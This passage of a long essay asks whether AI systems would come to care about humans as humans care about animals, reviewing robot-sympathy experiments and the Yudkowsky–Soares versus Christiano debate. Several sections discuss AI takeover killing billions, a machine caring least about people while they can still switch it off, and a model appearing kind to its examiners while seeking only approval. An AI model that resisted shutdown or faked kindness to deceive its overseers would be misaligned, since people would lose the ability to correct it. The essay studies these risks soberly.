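The surveys give the theory little support. Kirkland and colleagues found that neither a country's prosperity nor its murder rate predicted how wide its students' circles were. Within countries, people who trusted others more had slightly wider circles, but wide concern may cause trust rather than result from it. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) used representative samples of about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Respondents divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stranger from their country and someone closer to them, such as a relative, a friend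 or a neighbour. On average, strangers received about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel and 46 per cent in Ethiopia. People in richer countries gave strangers slightly less.

Neither survey directly tests Buchanan and Powell's claim about danger from outsiders, because most murderers kill people from their own society and people in a rich country can still feel threatened. Kirkland's estimates also have wide margins of error, so a moderate effect of prosperity could have gone undetected. The money experiment did not include animals, but it suggests that institutions matter, because migrants from more democratic countries gave more to strangers than other migrants living in the same place. The evidence is enough to reject the simple claim that wealth makes people care about a wider range of beings, but the claim about threat still needs a better test.

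What people stand to lose may matter as much as danger. jlmasterson cites research linking support for the abolition of slavery in Britain to the growth of manufacturing, whose owners depended less on income from slaves. Similarly, people have extended legal protection to animals most readily when they had little to lose.

### An agent without that history

Buchanan and Powell's theory describes beings that evolved among dangerous strangers and already cared about their families and friends. Safety lets such beings extend that concern to others, but it would not create concern in a machine that had none. A chess program, for example, is under no threat and cares about nobody. By the same reasoning, a machine would not automatically become tribal when threatened, because that response also evolved.

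If developers gave a machine some concern for people, it would matter whether they had also copied the human response to threat. With that response, the machine might care least about people while they could still switch it off, and more once they had become harmless. Humans have treated wolves this way. Americans paid hunters to exterminate them until few were left, then gave them legal protection in the 1970s. Without that response, the machine's concern might be steadier than human concern, since fear would not reduce it. We cannot learn from human history how such a machine would behave, because all the people in that history had the human response to threat.

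Singer's argument suggests the opposite order. As long as people can cut a machine's electricity or switch it off, it has to give them reasons they can accept, as the hunter did with his companions. A machine that no longer needed their agreement would be in the tyrant's position, and would stay impartial only if it cared about consistency or about people themselves.

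## Sympathy for robots and chatbots

Psychologists have tested what people do when a robot asks them not to switch it off. The robot was plastic and about half a metre tall, and few adults would claim that it could suffer. Simple robots like this are useful for studying human sympathy because they can produce the outward signs of pain without the pain. When somebody feels sorry for a whimpering dog, both are present, so it is hard to tell which one prompts the sympathy.

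### A robot that asked to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a humanoid robot called Nao. The participants planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled its replies. A voice on a loudspeaker then told the participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With 43 of them, the robot then begged not to be switched off and said it was scared it would stay dark.

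Of those 43 people, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who switched it off waited an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. Of the 14 people who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. A few gave reasons that had little to do with sympathy, such as curiosity about what it would do next.

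Horstmann and colleagues also had the robot joke and talk about itself with some participants and keep strictly to the task with others. People who met the chatty robot liked it better and felt more stress afterwards, but they were not significantly more likely to leave it on. The plea delayed people longest when it came from the businesslike robot (14.4 seconds, against 6.2 for the chatty one). The researchers think the outburst surprised these participants, who had to make sense of it because the robot had shown no feelings until then. If so, people sometimes hesitate for reasons other than sympathy.

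Horstmann and colleagues explain such reactions using the "media equation", a theory by the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass. According to this theory, people apply social rules to machines because, for thousands of years, only other humans showed rich social behaviour, so the human brain never had to learn to tell real social cues from fake ones. But the response seems less automatic than the theory implies, since participants with very negative attitudes to robots took about as long to switch Nao off whether or not it had pleaded.

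### A mistreated dinosaur

Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and her colleagues studied people's reactions to cruelty using a toy baby dinosaur called Pleo. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, 40 volunteers watched clips in which Pleo purred and babbled when someone showed it affection, and cried and choked when someone abused it. *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2012) reports that viewers were more physiologically aroused during the abuse, and that afterwards they felt worse and expressed concern for the robot. Arousal alone would be weak evidence of sympathy, because choking noises are unpleasant whatever makes them. Some volunteers had played with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, but this made no difference.

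IEEE Spectrum's *Brain Scans Show Humans Feel for Robots* describes how the team then scanned the brains of 14 people as they watched experimenters handle a woman in a green T-shirt, the green dinosaur or a green box. The box was a check on whether people were just reacting to the handling itself. Areas of the brain involved in emotion responded in similar ways to the woman and the robot, but responded more strongly to abuse of the woman. The result is tentative because only 14 people took part, and similar brain activity does not prove similar feelings.

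Getting to know a robot may not change this. *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socializing with a robot* (2019) scanned 26 people before and after they took a social robot home. The researchers expected the brain's response to a robot's apparent pain to become more like its response to a person's, but they found no such change.

### Frank, who likes to play

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, used a much simpler machine, the Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy that scuttles about and has no voice or facial expression. They gave 101 people a mallet and told them to hit the toy. Some participants had first read that the toy was called Frank, he was friendly but easily distracted, and his favourite colour was red. Others had read about an unnamed "object" that had got out of the building and behaved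 oddly ever since.

People hesitated for an average of 5.4 seconds before hitting Frank and 6.1 seconds before hitting the nameless object with a history, compared with 3.5 seconds when they had read no story. These differences only just reached statistical significance, even on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass. The effect was clearer when the toy lay still (6.5 seconds with a story and 2.6 without). The toy's movement made no overall difference, though researchers often assume that lifelike movement makes people see a robot as alive. Some participants disliked insects, which may have cancelled out any sympathy the scuttling produced.

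Darling's team also gave participants a questionnaire about their usual reactions to other people. Those who scored high on empathic concern, or compassion, hesitated for 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for those who scored low. A tendency to become personally distressed did not reliably predict hesitation. These results suggest that at least some of the hesitation came from concern for the toy and not from worry about breaking something valuable. Kate Darling said in an interview with Lalji (2015), *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, that people with high empathy did not care much about the toy until it had a name and a story, and that people respond to robots as they do to animals.

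The story did not change how the toy looked or moved, so some of the cues that produce sympathy are not visible. A robot also does not have to act hurt to produce sympathy. *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) found that bystanders were more distressed when a mistreated robot briefly shut down than when it reacted emotionally or did not react at all.

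### Giving robots electric shocks

People who feel for a robot will still harm it if somebody tells them to. Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim. Milgram's participants believed they were giving another person increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test, but the victim was an actor who received no shocks. In the version that Bartneck and Hu copied, where the victim was close by, 40 per cent of participants gave the maximum shock of 450 volts. All 20 of Bartneck and Hu's participants gave the robot 450 volts, though it shook its arms and said the shocks hurt. They showed compassion for it, but the experimenter could always persuade them to continue.

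The comparison is rough because the two groups lived in different countries about four decades apart. A participant who thinks a robot cannot feel also has no strong reason to refuse. The more interesting finding is that these participants felt compassion but still carried on. One would expect this if their compassion depended on the signs of pain, while their actions depended on whether they believed the robot could feel it.

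In a second experiment, Bartneck and Hu gave 25 students a hammer and told them to "kill" a small crawling robot, supposedly to stop it passing on its genes to the next generation. Horstmann and colleagues report that all the students did so and that most giggled or laughed, perhaps from tension. The students hit the robot fewer times if it had been good at following a torch beam, though they did not damage it reliably less. The camera failed to record sound in two thirds of the sessions, so Bartneck and Hu could not measure how long the students hesitated.

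Bartneck, Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, did measure hesitation, using a talking robot cat that helped people play a game. Participants took three times as long to switch the cat off if its suggestions had been intelligent and agreeable. Signs of pain can make people feel guilty as well. Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University had people shake a robot, and they felt guiltier if it made pitiful noises, according to Heise's *Study: Can humans feel compassion for robots?*

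People may be stricter when they judge someone else's conduct. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed participants 16 video clips of violence and found no significant difference between their moral ratings of abusing a human and of abusing a robot. Participants may have condemned the abuser's character without believing that the robot suffered, much as Aquinas condemned cruelty to animals because it could lead to cruelty to people.

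### Children and the closet

Children are a harder case because many of them believe that robots have feelings. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 90 children to Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden experimenter. Robovie showed them an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. A second experimenter then interrupted the game and put Robovie in a closet, while it protested that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark.

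In interviews afterwards, 54 per cent of the children said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet. Almost all (98 per cent) said it would be wrong to do this to a person, and none objected to doing it to a broom. But 60 per cent thought Robovie had feelings, and 81 per cent rejected the suggestion that somebody was controlling it. A child who objects to shutting a robot in a closet because they believe it is frightened is reasoning sensibly from a false belief. Robovie's speech and gestures had misled many of the children, whereas most adults who hesitated over a Hexbug presumably knew it was a toy.

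The table gives the percentage of each age group who agreed. The researchers asked about crushing in a story in which aliens find Robovie on an Earth without people.

| | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| It would be wrong to crush Robovie and recycle the material | 87% | 93% | 57% |
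| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17% | 12% | 3% |

The oldest children were the least likely to believe that Robovie had feelings or to object to its treatment, which suggests that knowing about machines reduces this kind of concern. Many of the younger children saw Robovie as roughly like a pet, which people may buy and sell but should not hurt. The children objected mostly in the interview, and hardly any said anything while the experimenter was putting Robovie away.

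### When the machine can talk

Chatbots lack some of the cues that robots have. Kuster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, call a human-like face an exceptionally strong cue, and *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* found that people may empathise more with a physical robot than with a simulated one. But language alone can be enough. WGBH's *No Mercy for Robots* (2013) quotes a description of an experiment in which a computer with no face or voice answered questions, and people still returned its favours and retaliated against it. Today's chatbots provide a much stronger cue because they hold long conversations about their users' lives.

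Some people think that AI systems can feel. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) presents the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of nationally representative samples of American adults. Respondents attributed more of a mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021, and by 2023 about one in five believed that some AI was already sentient. Among respondents who did not rule out sentient AI, the median guess was that it would arrive within five years. Support for banning technologies related to AI sentience also rose, so people who expect machines to have feelings do not necessarily welcome them.

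The survey came before the best-known case of mass attachment to a chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's standard model, with GPT-5. Many users complained that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. Users protested again when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company said that only about 0.1 per cent of its users still chose the model on a given day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people.

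Grief of this kind is good evidence of attachment but weaker evidence of compassion. A man may be miserable when his favourite café closes without worrying about how the café feels. Some users of GPT-4o may have been concerned for the model itself, but their losses were mostly personal: a confidant, a familiar way of talking and a daily routine. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, showed a similar gap between attachment and moral concern. Kahn and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 3,000 posts in online forums about Aibo. About 60 per cent of the posts attributed mental states to it and nearly as many treated it as a social companion, but only 12 per cent suggested that it had any moral standing. A better test of compassion for a chatbot is whether users would give something up for a model they could never talk to again.

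Chatbots are also a less clear test than toys. We can be confident that sympathy for a Hexbug is a mistake, but less confident that sympathy for a chatbot is, because philosophers and scientists disagree about whether a language model could feel anything.

### Whether sympathy detects suffering

These experiments suggest that people's kindness to animals depends on signs that can be present without suffering. A loudspeaker or a few lines about Frank may produce the same sort of concern as an injured animal, while a being that suffers without giving the signs may get no help. People's response to infant-like features and their indifference to animals unlike themselves both fit this view.

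Every method of detection relies on signs. A smoke alarm is a reasonably good way to detect fires even though burnt toast sometimes sets it off. Until recently, almost anything that cried out when somebody hit it was an animal, and it was usually in pain, so human sympathy could track suffering fairly well, at least in animals with a voice and a readable face. Machines that imitate distress make those signs less reliable. They show that sympathy can be fooled, but not that it never detects suffering.

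People also correct their sympathy with knowledge. Most of those who heard Nao beg switched it off anyway, and everyone in the Milgram experiment gave the robot the strongest shock. They could do this with a fairly clear conscience because they knew what a robot was. But false beliefs can override sympathy just as effectively. Some seventeenth-century followers of Descartes believed that animals were machines and reportedly dismissed the cries of the dogs they cut open as mechanical noise. People who persuade themselves that pigs feel little do something similar.

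Knowledge can also create concern for animals that show few outward signs of suffering. Lobsters have no facial expressions and do not cry out, yet Britain's 2022 sentience act covers them because of scientific evidence. Some of that evidence came from an experiment in which the biologists Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to abandon a shell if it was a kind they liked less. A simple reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell, so the result suggests that the crabs were weighing something unpleasant against the value of the shell. Seeing a crab change shells does not stir sympathy by itself. An observer has to work out what the behaviour might mean, and the conclusion matters only to someone who already thinks that suffering is bad.

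This kind of evidence is harder to get for chatbots. Unlike a crab, a language model has learned from a vast number of descriptions of pain, so it could write convincingly about its suffering whether or not it felt any.

Human care therefore depends on more than appearances. People's first reaction depends heavily on them, but what people believe about the victim then affects whether they act on that reaction. Evidence can also make them care about animals that prompt no such reaction.

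### Care that reaches the wrong target

Empathy that is easily fooled can extend to beings that have almost nothing in common with the person who feels it. The student holding the mallet is not related to the Hexbug and gains nothing by sparing it. If a powerful machine had empathy this easily triggered, people would not need to resemble it or be useful to it to get its sympathy. They could plead with it, as Nao pleaded with the students in Horstmann's experiment. That would protect them only a little, since 30 of the 43 students switched the robot off.

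The more the students knew about robots, the less reason they had to take Nao's plea seriously. But a machine that investigated a human plea would find real fear behind it. That knowledge would give the machine a stronger reason to show mercy, provided it cared about suffering.

A mind that did not respond to such cues could not come to care in this way. It might recognise a scream as a sign of pain, but its motive to help would have to come from elsewhere. If it had such a motive, it might be fairer than people, because a silent lobster could matter to it as much as a crying child in the same amount of pain.

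## Whether the causes of human kindness would recur in a machine

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a machine would acquire a motive to help people unless its makers knew how to give it one. They think kindness arose in humans because their ancestors had a particular kind of brain and lived in a particular kind of group, and that developers are reproducing neither. The most detailed reply comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. He thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, but he finds it plausible that an AI would care at least slightly about what weaker beings want, as people do about cows. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are far too sure that it would not.

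### Wincing at someone else's toe

In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a person who winces when somebody else drops a rock on their own toe. They guess that the explanation starts with tribal politics, in which an early human needed to know who was a friend and who was about to betray her. Brains are very hard to predict, but she had a similar one, so she could pretend to be the other person, with that person's knowledge and wishes, and notice what she then thought. Pretending also affected her own feelings, so imagining someone's pain hurt her a little.

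They argue that gradient descent cannot take this shortcut, because an AI at the start of training has no humanlike brain to reuse, no toes, and no nerves that signal pain. It must learn from scratch to model something unlike itself, and it can do so without having any mechanism that works like pain. They compare people who expect an AI to have empathy to someone who has seen only biological arms and expects a robot arm to be full of blood. Animals need blood to power their arms, but a robot arm can use an electric motor instead.

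Sutskever starts from the same picture of the brain but draws a more hopeful conclusion, because he thinks this way of modelling others is the most efficient. Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably reply that it is efficient only for a mind that resembles the minds it models. Language models are an unusual case because they learn to predict human writers in pretraining and settle into one character, the helpful assistant, only in post-training. A model may therefore represent itself with machinery it first developed to represent people. This reverses the human order but could produce a similar overlap between self and others. The overlap might still not give the model any wish to relieve pain.

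### Whether overlap produces a motive

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that overlap between the brain's descriptions of oneself and others does produce a motive, and that evolution did not have to add empathy as a special feature. The brain receives simple rewards and punishments, such as a sweet taste or a burn, in a limited number of situations. It has to learn to predict them in all other situations from its internal description of each one. The descriptions of "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" overlap because keeping separate copies of every concept for oneself and others would be wasteful. A predictor that has learned to rate the first as bad will therefore tend to rate the second as bad too.

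On this account, empathy begins as an error of generalisation that even an agent with purely selfish rewards would make. The error should be smaller for beings less like oneself, and Millidge cites the decline in human empathy for more distantly related species. He thinks an AI that learned to predict its rewards in this way might come to care about people if it represented their experiences much as it represented its own. Training on human text could help, but he accepts that a machine spread across a data centre would have a very different existence from a person with one body.

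Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replies in *Against empathy-by-default* with the example of tofu and feta. They look similar and go on the same fork, but liking tofu does not make an adult who has tried both like feta. Once the two have different consequences, the brain learns to distinguish them. Similarly, a man who eats tofu tastes it and feels full, but when his friend Ahmed eats tofu, the man tastes nothing and stays hungry. His brain should soon learn that only his own meals bring a reward. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing somebody else get one, but the feeling would not last. Byrnes concludes that lasting empathy requires some specific mechanism that evolved to maintain it. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he gives the general rule that a learned desire persists only if it captures a lasting pattern in the rewards.

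Byrnes has the better argument about lasting motives, at least if the brain learns roughly as both men describe. He does not deny the overlap, such as rat neurons that respond both to the animal's own pain and to another's. He suggests that evolution may have used the overlap as an ingredient.

For a machine, this makes the rewards more important than the overlap. A language model never eats or burns itself, so it has no obvious pleasures and pains of its own that could extend to people, which is a difficulty for Millidge. But developers can reward a model when its users are better off, which would make users' welfare a lasting pattern in the rewards. By Byrnes's rule, a desire for their welfare could persist as long as such training continued. However, users' approval would predict the reward at least as well as their welfare does, so the model might come to want approval instead.

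### Other ways to earn trust

Soares has another reason to expect machines to lack kindness. He thinks kindness spread among human ancestors because it helped people have more children, presumably by leading others to trust them and form alliances with them. But being kind, in the sense of adopting some of another person's goals, is only one way to earn trust. A mind could also build a long record of honesty, let its partners inspect its reasoning, or merge with a partner. The last two might be easier for software than for people.

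Yudkowsky and Soares make the same kind of argument about curiosity in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another supplement to their book. People investigate strange noises partly because they enjoy finding things out. A different mind could estimate how useful the information is likely to be and investigate whenever it seems worth the effort, without enjoying it. Stockfish, a chess program, doesn't need to enjoy winning to beat the best human players. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same argument applies to most human emotions, including those behind friendship.

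Christiano doubts that one can predict so much from the function kindness served. Natural selection hardly acts against very small amounts of kindness because they reduce fitness so little, so whether a mind has them depends mostly on quirks of how it learns. He knows of no persuasive argument that a brain grown from a genome has quirks that lead to kindness while a network trained by gradient descent does not. He also rejects the simple explanation that humans are kind to outsiders because they cannot tell outsiders from relatives, since people care a little about cows, which they can easily tell from relatives.

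This is a strong reply to anyone who is certain that machines will lack kindness, but it gives no positive reason to expect kindness. The point about cows is weaker than it looks, because people can still have a feeling when they know it has the wrong target. Some people who heard the robot Nao beg felt sorry for it, though they knew it was a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. If so, the existence of other strategies shows that a machine could do without kindness, but not how likely that is.

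### Ten causes of kindness

Even a mind that earned trust by adopting some of its partners' goals might not be kind in a way people would recognise. Soares points out that it would have to settle how many of those goals to adopt, how long to be patient, what counts as cheating and how to guard against fakes. Humans settled these matters in one particular way. For example, people have learned to watch for the way power tends to corrupt them, but they would not know to watch for a different sort of power that might corrupt a machine.

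Yudkowsky has listed about ten circumstances that helped to make humans kind. Among them, humans needed to trade favours, mostly lived near their allies, used empathy to predict one another, could not work out exactly who was related to whom, and later acquired universal religions. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were better at mathematics when they first formed large groups. These aliens might have evolved separate instincts toward relatives who share 50 per cent of their inheritance and those who share 12.5 per cent, and never developed a general goodwill that could extend to strangers.

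Christiano thinks a long list of causes is evidence against the claim that kindness is rare, because if ten unrelated things happened to make humans kinder, other minds will probably have some causes of their own. Whether he is right depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten unrelated causes, each with a 50 per cent chance of being present in a given mind. About one mind in a thousand will be kind if kindness requires all ten, and all but about one in a thousand will be kind if any one is enough. If each cause adds a little, most minds will be somewhat kind, since 89 per cent will have between three and seven of them.

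The causes on Yudkowsky's list do seem to contribute separately, so kindness can survive without one of them. A person without religion can be kind, and so can one who rarely trades favours. Christiano's reply is therefore a good one about how common kindness is among intelligent species that evolved in groups. It is less convincing for machines, because the calculation assumes that the causes are independent. Most of them depend on being an animal that lives among others of similar strength and needs their help, so a mind that was never such an animal could lack nearly all of them at once.

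### Imitation and selection

Christiano answers that machines have their own causes of kindness. Developers train language models to closely imitate humans, who are known to be somewhat kind. During training, being good to people is usually an excellent strategy, and the people around a model constantly expect it to appear kind. Developers are also trying to make models that treat people well, whereas nobody was trying to make humans kind. Christiano thinks these pressures look stronger than the ones that acted on human ancestors, who often had something to gain from cruelty.

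A model can learn kind behaviour by imitation, without repeating the history that made humans kind, because millions of books and conversations describe that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares object that culture shaped people through its effects on human brains, so raising an AI like a child would not have the same result. They seem right about a child's attachments and sense of shame, but a model evidently does learn what a kind person would write, along with what a cruel one would. Imitation therefore gives a model the ability to play a kind character, and post-training has to make that character the usual one. A model that consistently plays a kind character does not necessarily care about others. If developers come to rely less on imitation and more on rewarding models for completing tasks, the human example will also have less influence.

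Selecting models for kind treatment of people leaves a similar gap. Training changes a model according to what it does, and several motives could lead it to do the same thing. A model that gives a frightened user good advice may want the user to be well, or want a high rating, or have no wish that fits either description. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food and sex, and their descendants still have those urges but now eat ice cream that harms their health and use condoms to have sex without producing children.

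Christiano finds this use of evolution one-sided. Yudkowsky accepts that human kindness survived in conditions very different from those that produced it, yet he expects that kindness would not survive in machines that had been under apparently stronger pressure to be kind. The objection is fair, and the human examples partly support it. Parental feeling spread to pugs, but owners who dote on a pug generally still love their children, so an urge can extend to new objects without being lost for the old ones. However, Christiano's objection depends on the assumption that training gives a machine an urge towards people's welfare to begin with.

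How well others can detect faked kindness also matters. Soares mentions, as evidence for the view he opposes, that people without a conscience have never taken over the human population. Others notice that they do not really care and avoid dealing with them, so caring may have been the easiest way to seem caring. In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise suggest that early humans' limited ability to deceive one another mattered. Developers can examine a model in ways that early humans could not examine one another. But if a model became much better than its examiners at predicting what would please them, it could seem kind without being kind.

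Christiano finds one of his opponents' arguments compelling. They argue that human motives formed when people were not clever enough to pursue their interests without them, and that if selection had kept working on humans after they became clever, it might eventually have removed their kindness. Developers keep training a model as it becomes more capable, so they might remove its kindness in the same way. Christiano replies that this is a danger only if kindness puts a model at a disadvantage in training, and he agrees that enough training of that kind would stop a model from being kind. This disagreement is more practical than most of the others because developers choose the training tasks. Kindness would be a disadvantage in a task that rewards a model for winning a negotiation by any means, but not in one that rewards it for teaching a child to read.

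### What one kind species can show

A simpler argument underlies these replies. Humans are the only highly intelligent beings anyone has observed, and they are somewhat kind. Christiano thinks it is strange to conclude from that single case that the next kind of mind will almost certainly have no kindness at all.

Human kindness is evidence about whether an AI would be kind. The usual objection is that any species could mistake its own peculiarities for common traits. Christiano accepts that this objection would work against a prediction that AIs will like art, since humans ask about art only because they happen to like it. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, whatever the species itself was like, so humans did not choose the question to fit the answer.

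How strongly human kindness suggests that a machine would be kind depends on what machines have in common with humans. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* trials as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which gives two thirds after one success in one trial. Nobody in this debate relies on that figure, and the rule assumes that the next trial is of the same kind as the last. Soares sums up Christiano's reasoning more loosely, saying that one case might justify a starting estimate of about 50 per cent, and that arguments about the peculiarities of human history might lower it to 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent.

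Yudkowsky and Soares think those peculiarities matter so much that kindness might not appear reliably even if evolution started again from the same primates. The capuchins and the dolphin that adopted other species' infants are some evidence against this, but they also raise helpless young, so they reveal little about machines. But a language model, unlike an alien, is connected to humans because it learned from their writing.

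### Whether intelligence brings empathy by itself

Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to care about others no matter how its makers train it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject this view, present a version in which a stupid AI might fail to understand suffering, but an intelligent one would truly understand it and would therefore have to care.

The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, which holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, which can serve many different goals. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Somebody urges it to change itself into a being that enjoys happiness. It correctly predicts that it would be glad of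 the change afterwards, but it refuses because it also predicts that it would then make fewer cubes. For much the same reason, a person would refuse a pill that created an obsession with titanium cubes, even knowing that they would be grateful after taking it.

People who otherwise disagree accept much of this. Millidge expects any powerful predictor to learn to model other minds because this greatly improves its predictions, but he adds that a machine could simulate somebody's distress perfectly and feel nothing. The economist Bryan Caplan doubts Yudkowsky's forecasts, but when Yudkowsky asked him which parts of the case he rejected, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He found the rest of the statement too full of jargon to judge. Human psychopaths are also some evidence for the thesis, since they can be good at predicting others and still not care about them.

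The main philosophical objection comes from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If it is a fact that needless suffering is bad, a superintelligence might discover that fact as it would discover a theorem, and then stop causing needless suffering. But a mind without human feelings would have to be able to discover moral facts, and the discovery would have to move it to act. Moral internalism holds that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motive with it, but Yudkowsky explicitly denies this in his statement of the thesis.

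Ordinary experience does not settle whether internalism is right. A man may say that factory farming is wrong and keep buying its products. An internalist can reply that he has a motive to stop but likes bacon more, or that he does not sincerely believe what he says. The second answer has a drawback. If nobody sincerely believes a moral claim unless it moves them, a machine could know everything about suffering and write excellent books on ethics without ever holding the belief that would change its conduct.

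Another form of the objection is that a conscious being knows from its own experience that suffering is bad, and might infer that it is bad for others. Nobody knows whether a machine would be conscious. Even if it were, it would still have to get from "my suffering is bad" to "your suffering gives me a reason to act". A being that cares only about itself could reject that step, just as the tyrant could reject Singer's argument for impartiality.

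The orthogonality thesis is therefore a good answer to people who think that kindness is guaranteed. But it only concerns which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible, so Christiano can accept all of it and still make claims about which ones training is likely to produce. A titanium-cube maximiser may be possible and still be very unlikely to result from training on human text.

### Where the comparison with animals goes wrong

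If machines do not share the causes of human conduct towards animals, the animal analogy can mislead in both directions. It is too hopeful in these respects:

- A machine has no helpless young. Parental care is the best-supported source of human tenderness towards animals, and nothing in the making of a language model clearly corresponds to it.
- A machine has no body like a person's. It has never stubbed a toe or gone hungry, so it cannot draw on memories of its own pain when it meets somebody else's.
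- Humans might be a small minority of the beings it cared about. When Sutskever proposed an AI that cares about all sentient life, Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs.
- Developers can go on changing a machine after it becomes intelligent. People's fondness for animals has had to survive only slow and weak selection, whereas training could quickly remove a machine's concern if concern lowered its scores.

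It is too gloomy in these:

- A machine has no appetite for meat, so it would have no reason to farm people as they farm chickens, though it might want the land and electricity that people use.
- A machine has makers who want it to treat people well, and who can test it and train it again if it does not. No cow ever had a hand in choosing which humans would have descendants.
- A machine can share a language with people. A pig cannot explain what is wrong with its pen, and even a well-meaning farmer has to guess. Christiano expects that most people who wanted to help a weaker species would ask it what it wanted, if it could answer, and would give up any plan that it regarded as murder. A machine that cared even slightly about people could do the same.

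## What language models have learned about animals

Researchers can already test part of Christiano's argument that models acquire kindness by imitating people. Language models advise cooks, farmers and pet owners, and some can book tickets or operate simulated machines, though they do not yet have the power over humans that humans have over cattle. Nearly everything they have learned about animals comes from human writing. Their treatment of animals is therefore some evidence of how much human concern for animals a machine can pick up from text, and how much of people's selectivity about which animals to care for it picks up too.

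### From human text to a model's answers

During pretraining, a model learns that "We buried our old dog under" is likely to be followed by a favourite tree, and "Rub the pork shoulder with" by salt. After billions of such sentences, it associates dogs with names, vets and grief, and pigs with weights, prices and cuts, even if nobody has written that pigs matter less. *Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, 2022), an early survey of the problem, argued that models trained this way reproduce the euphemisms people use about animals and the habit of denying that animals have minds. But the training text also includes Peter Singer's books and posts by people who adore their rabbits, so a model also learns the case against those habits.

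Post-training affects which of this material the model produces by default. If raters prefer a pork recipe to a lecture about pigs, the model will learn to give the recipe. Developers have worked hard to stop models abusing groups of people but have paid much less attention to animals. Takeshita and Rzepka (2024), in *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research*, found that neither OpenAI's GPT models nor Delphi, a model built to make moral judgements, rejected speciesist practices. When they added an anti-speciesist instruction, GPT-4 gave the non-speciesist answer more often than the speciesist one, so it had evidently learned both.

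Post-training may also change a model's view of animals by accident. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) compared ordinary chat models with versions whose internal activity had been altered to make them claim to be conscious. The altered versions answered survey questions more as humans do, and attributed different capacities to animals than the originals did. Training a model to deny that it has a mind might therefore affect its beliefs about animal minds, though altering a model's internal activity can have many side effects.

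### Knowing, stating and acting

A model's high score on a test about animals could mean that it can describe what humane people think, that it states their view as its own, or that it acts on that view even when that means giving something up. Only acting on the view helps animals. The same differences exist in people. A schoolgirl can explain why Jains avoid onions without thinking it wrong to eat one. She can write that battery cages are cruel because she believes it or because her teacher will approve. She can also pay twice as much for eggs from hens that go outdoors.

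*The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (Ghose et al., 2024) mainly measured knowledge. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered questions about animals from assigned moral perspectives, and the answers were scored on how much they considered the animals' interests. For chickens, the average score was 3 out of 100 from the perspective of someone who values animals only for their usefulness, 57 for public opinion and 96 for an ethic of care. For cows, the averages were 2, 54 and 97. The scores depended heavily on the assigned perspective and hardly at all on the species. The models could evidently write from any of these perspectives, but the scores do not show which one they would use if none were assigned.

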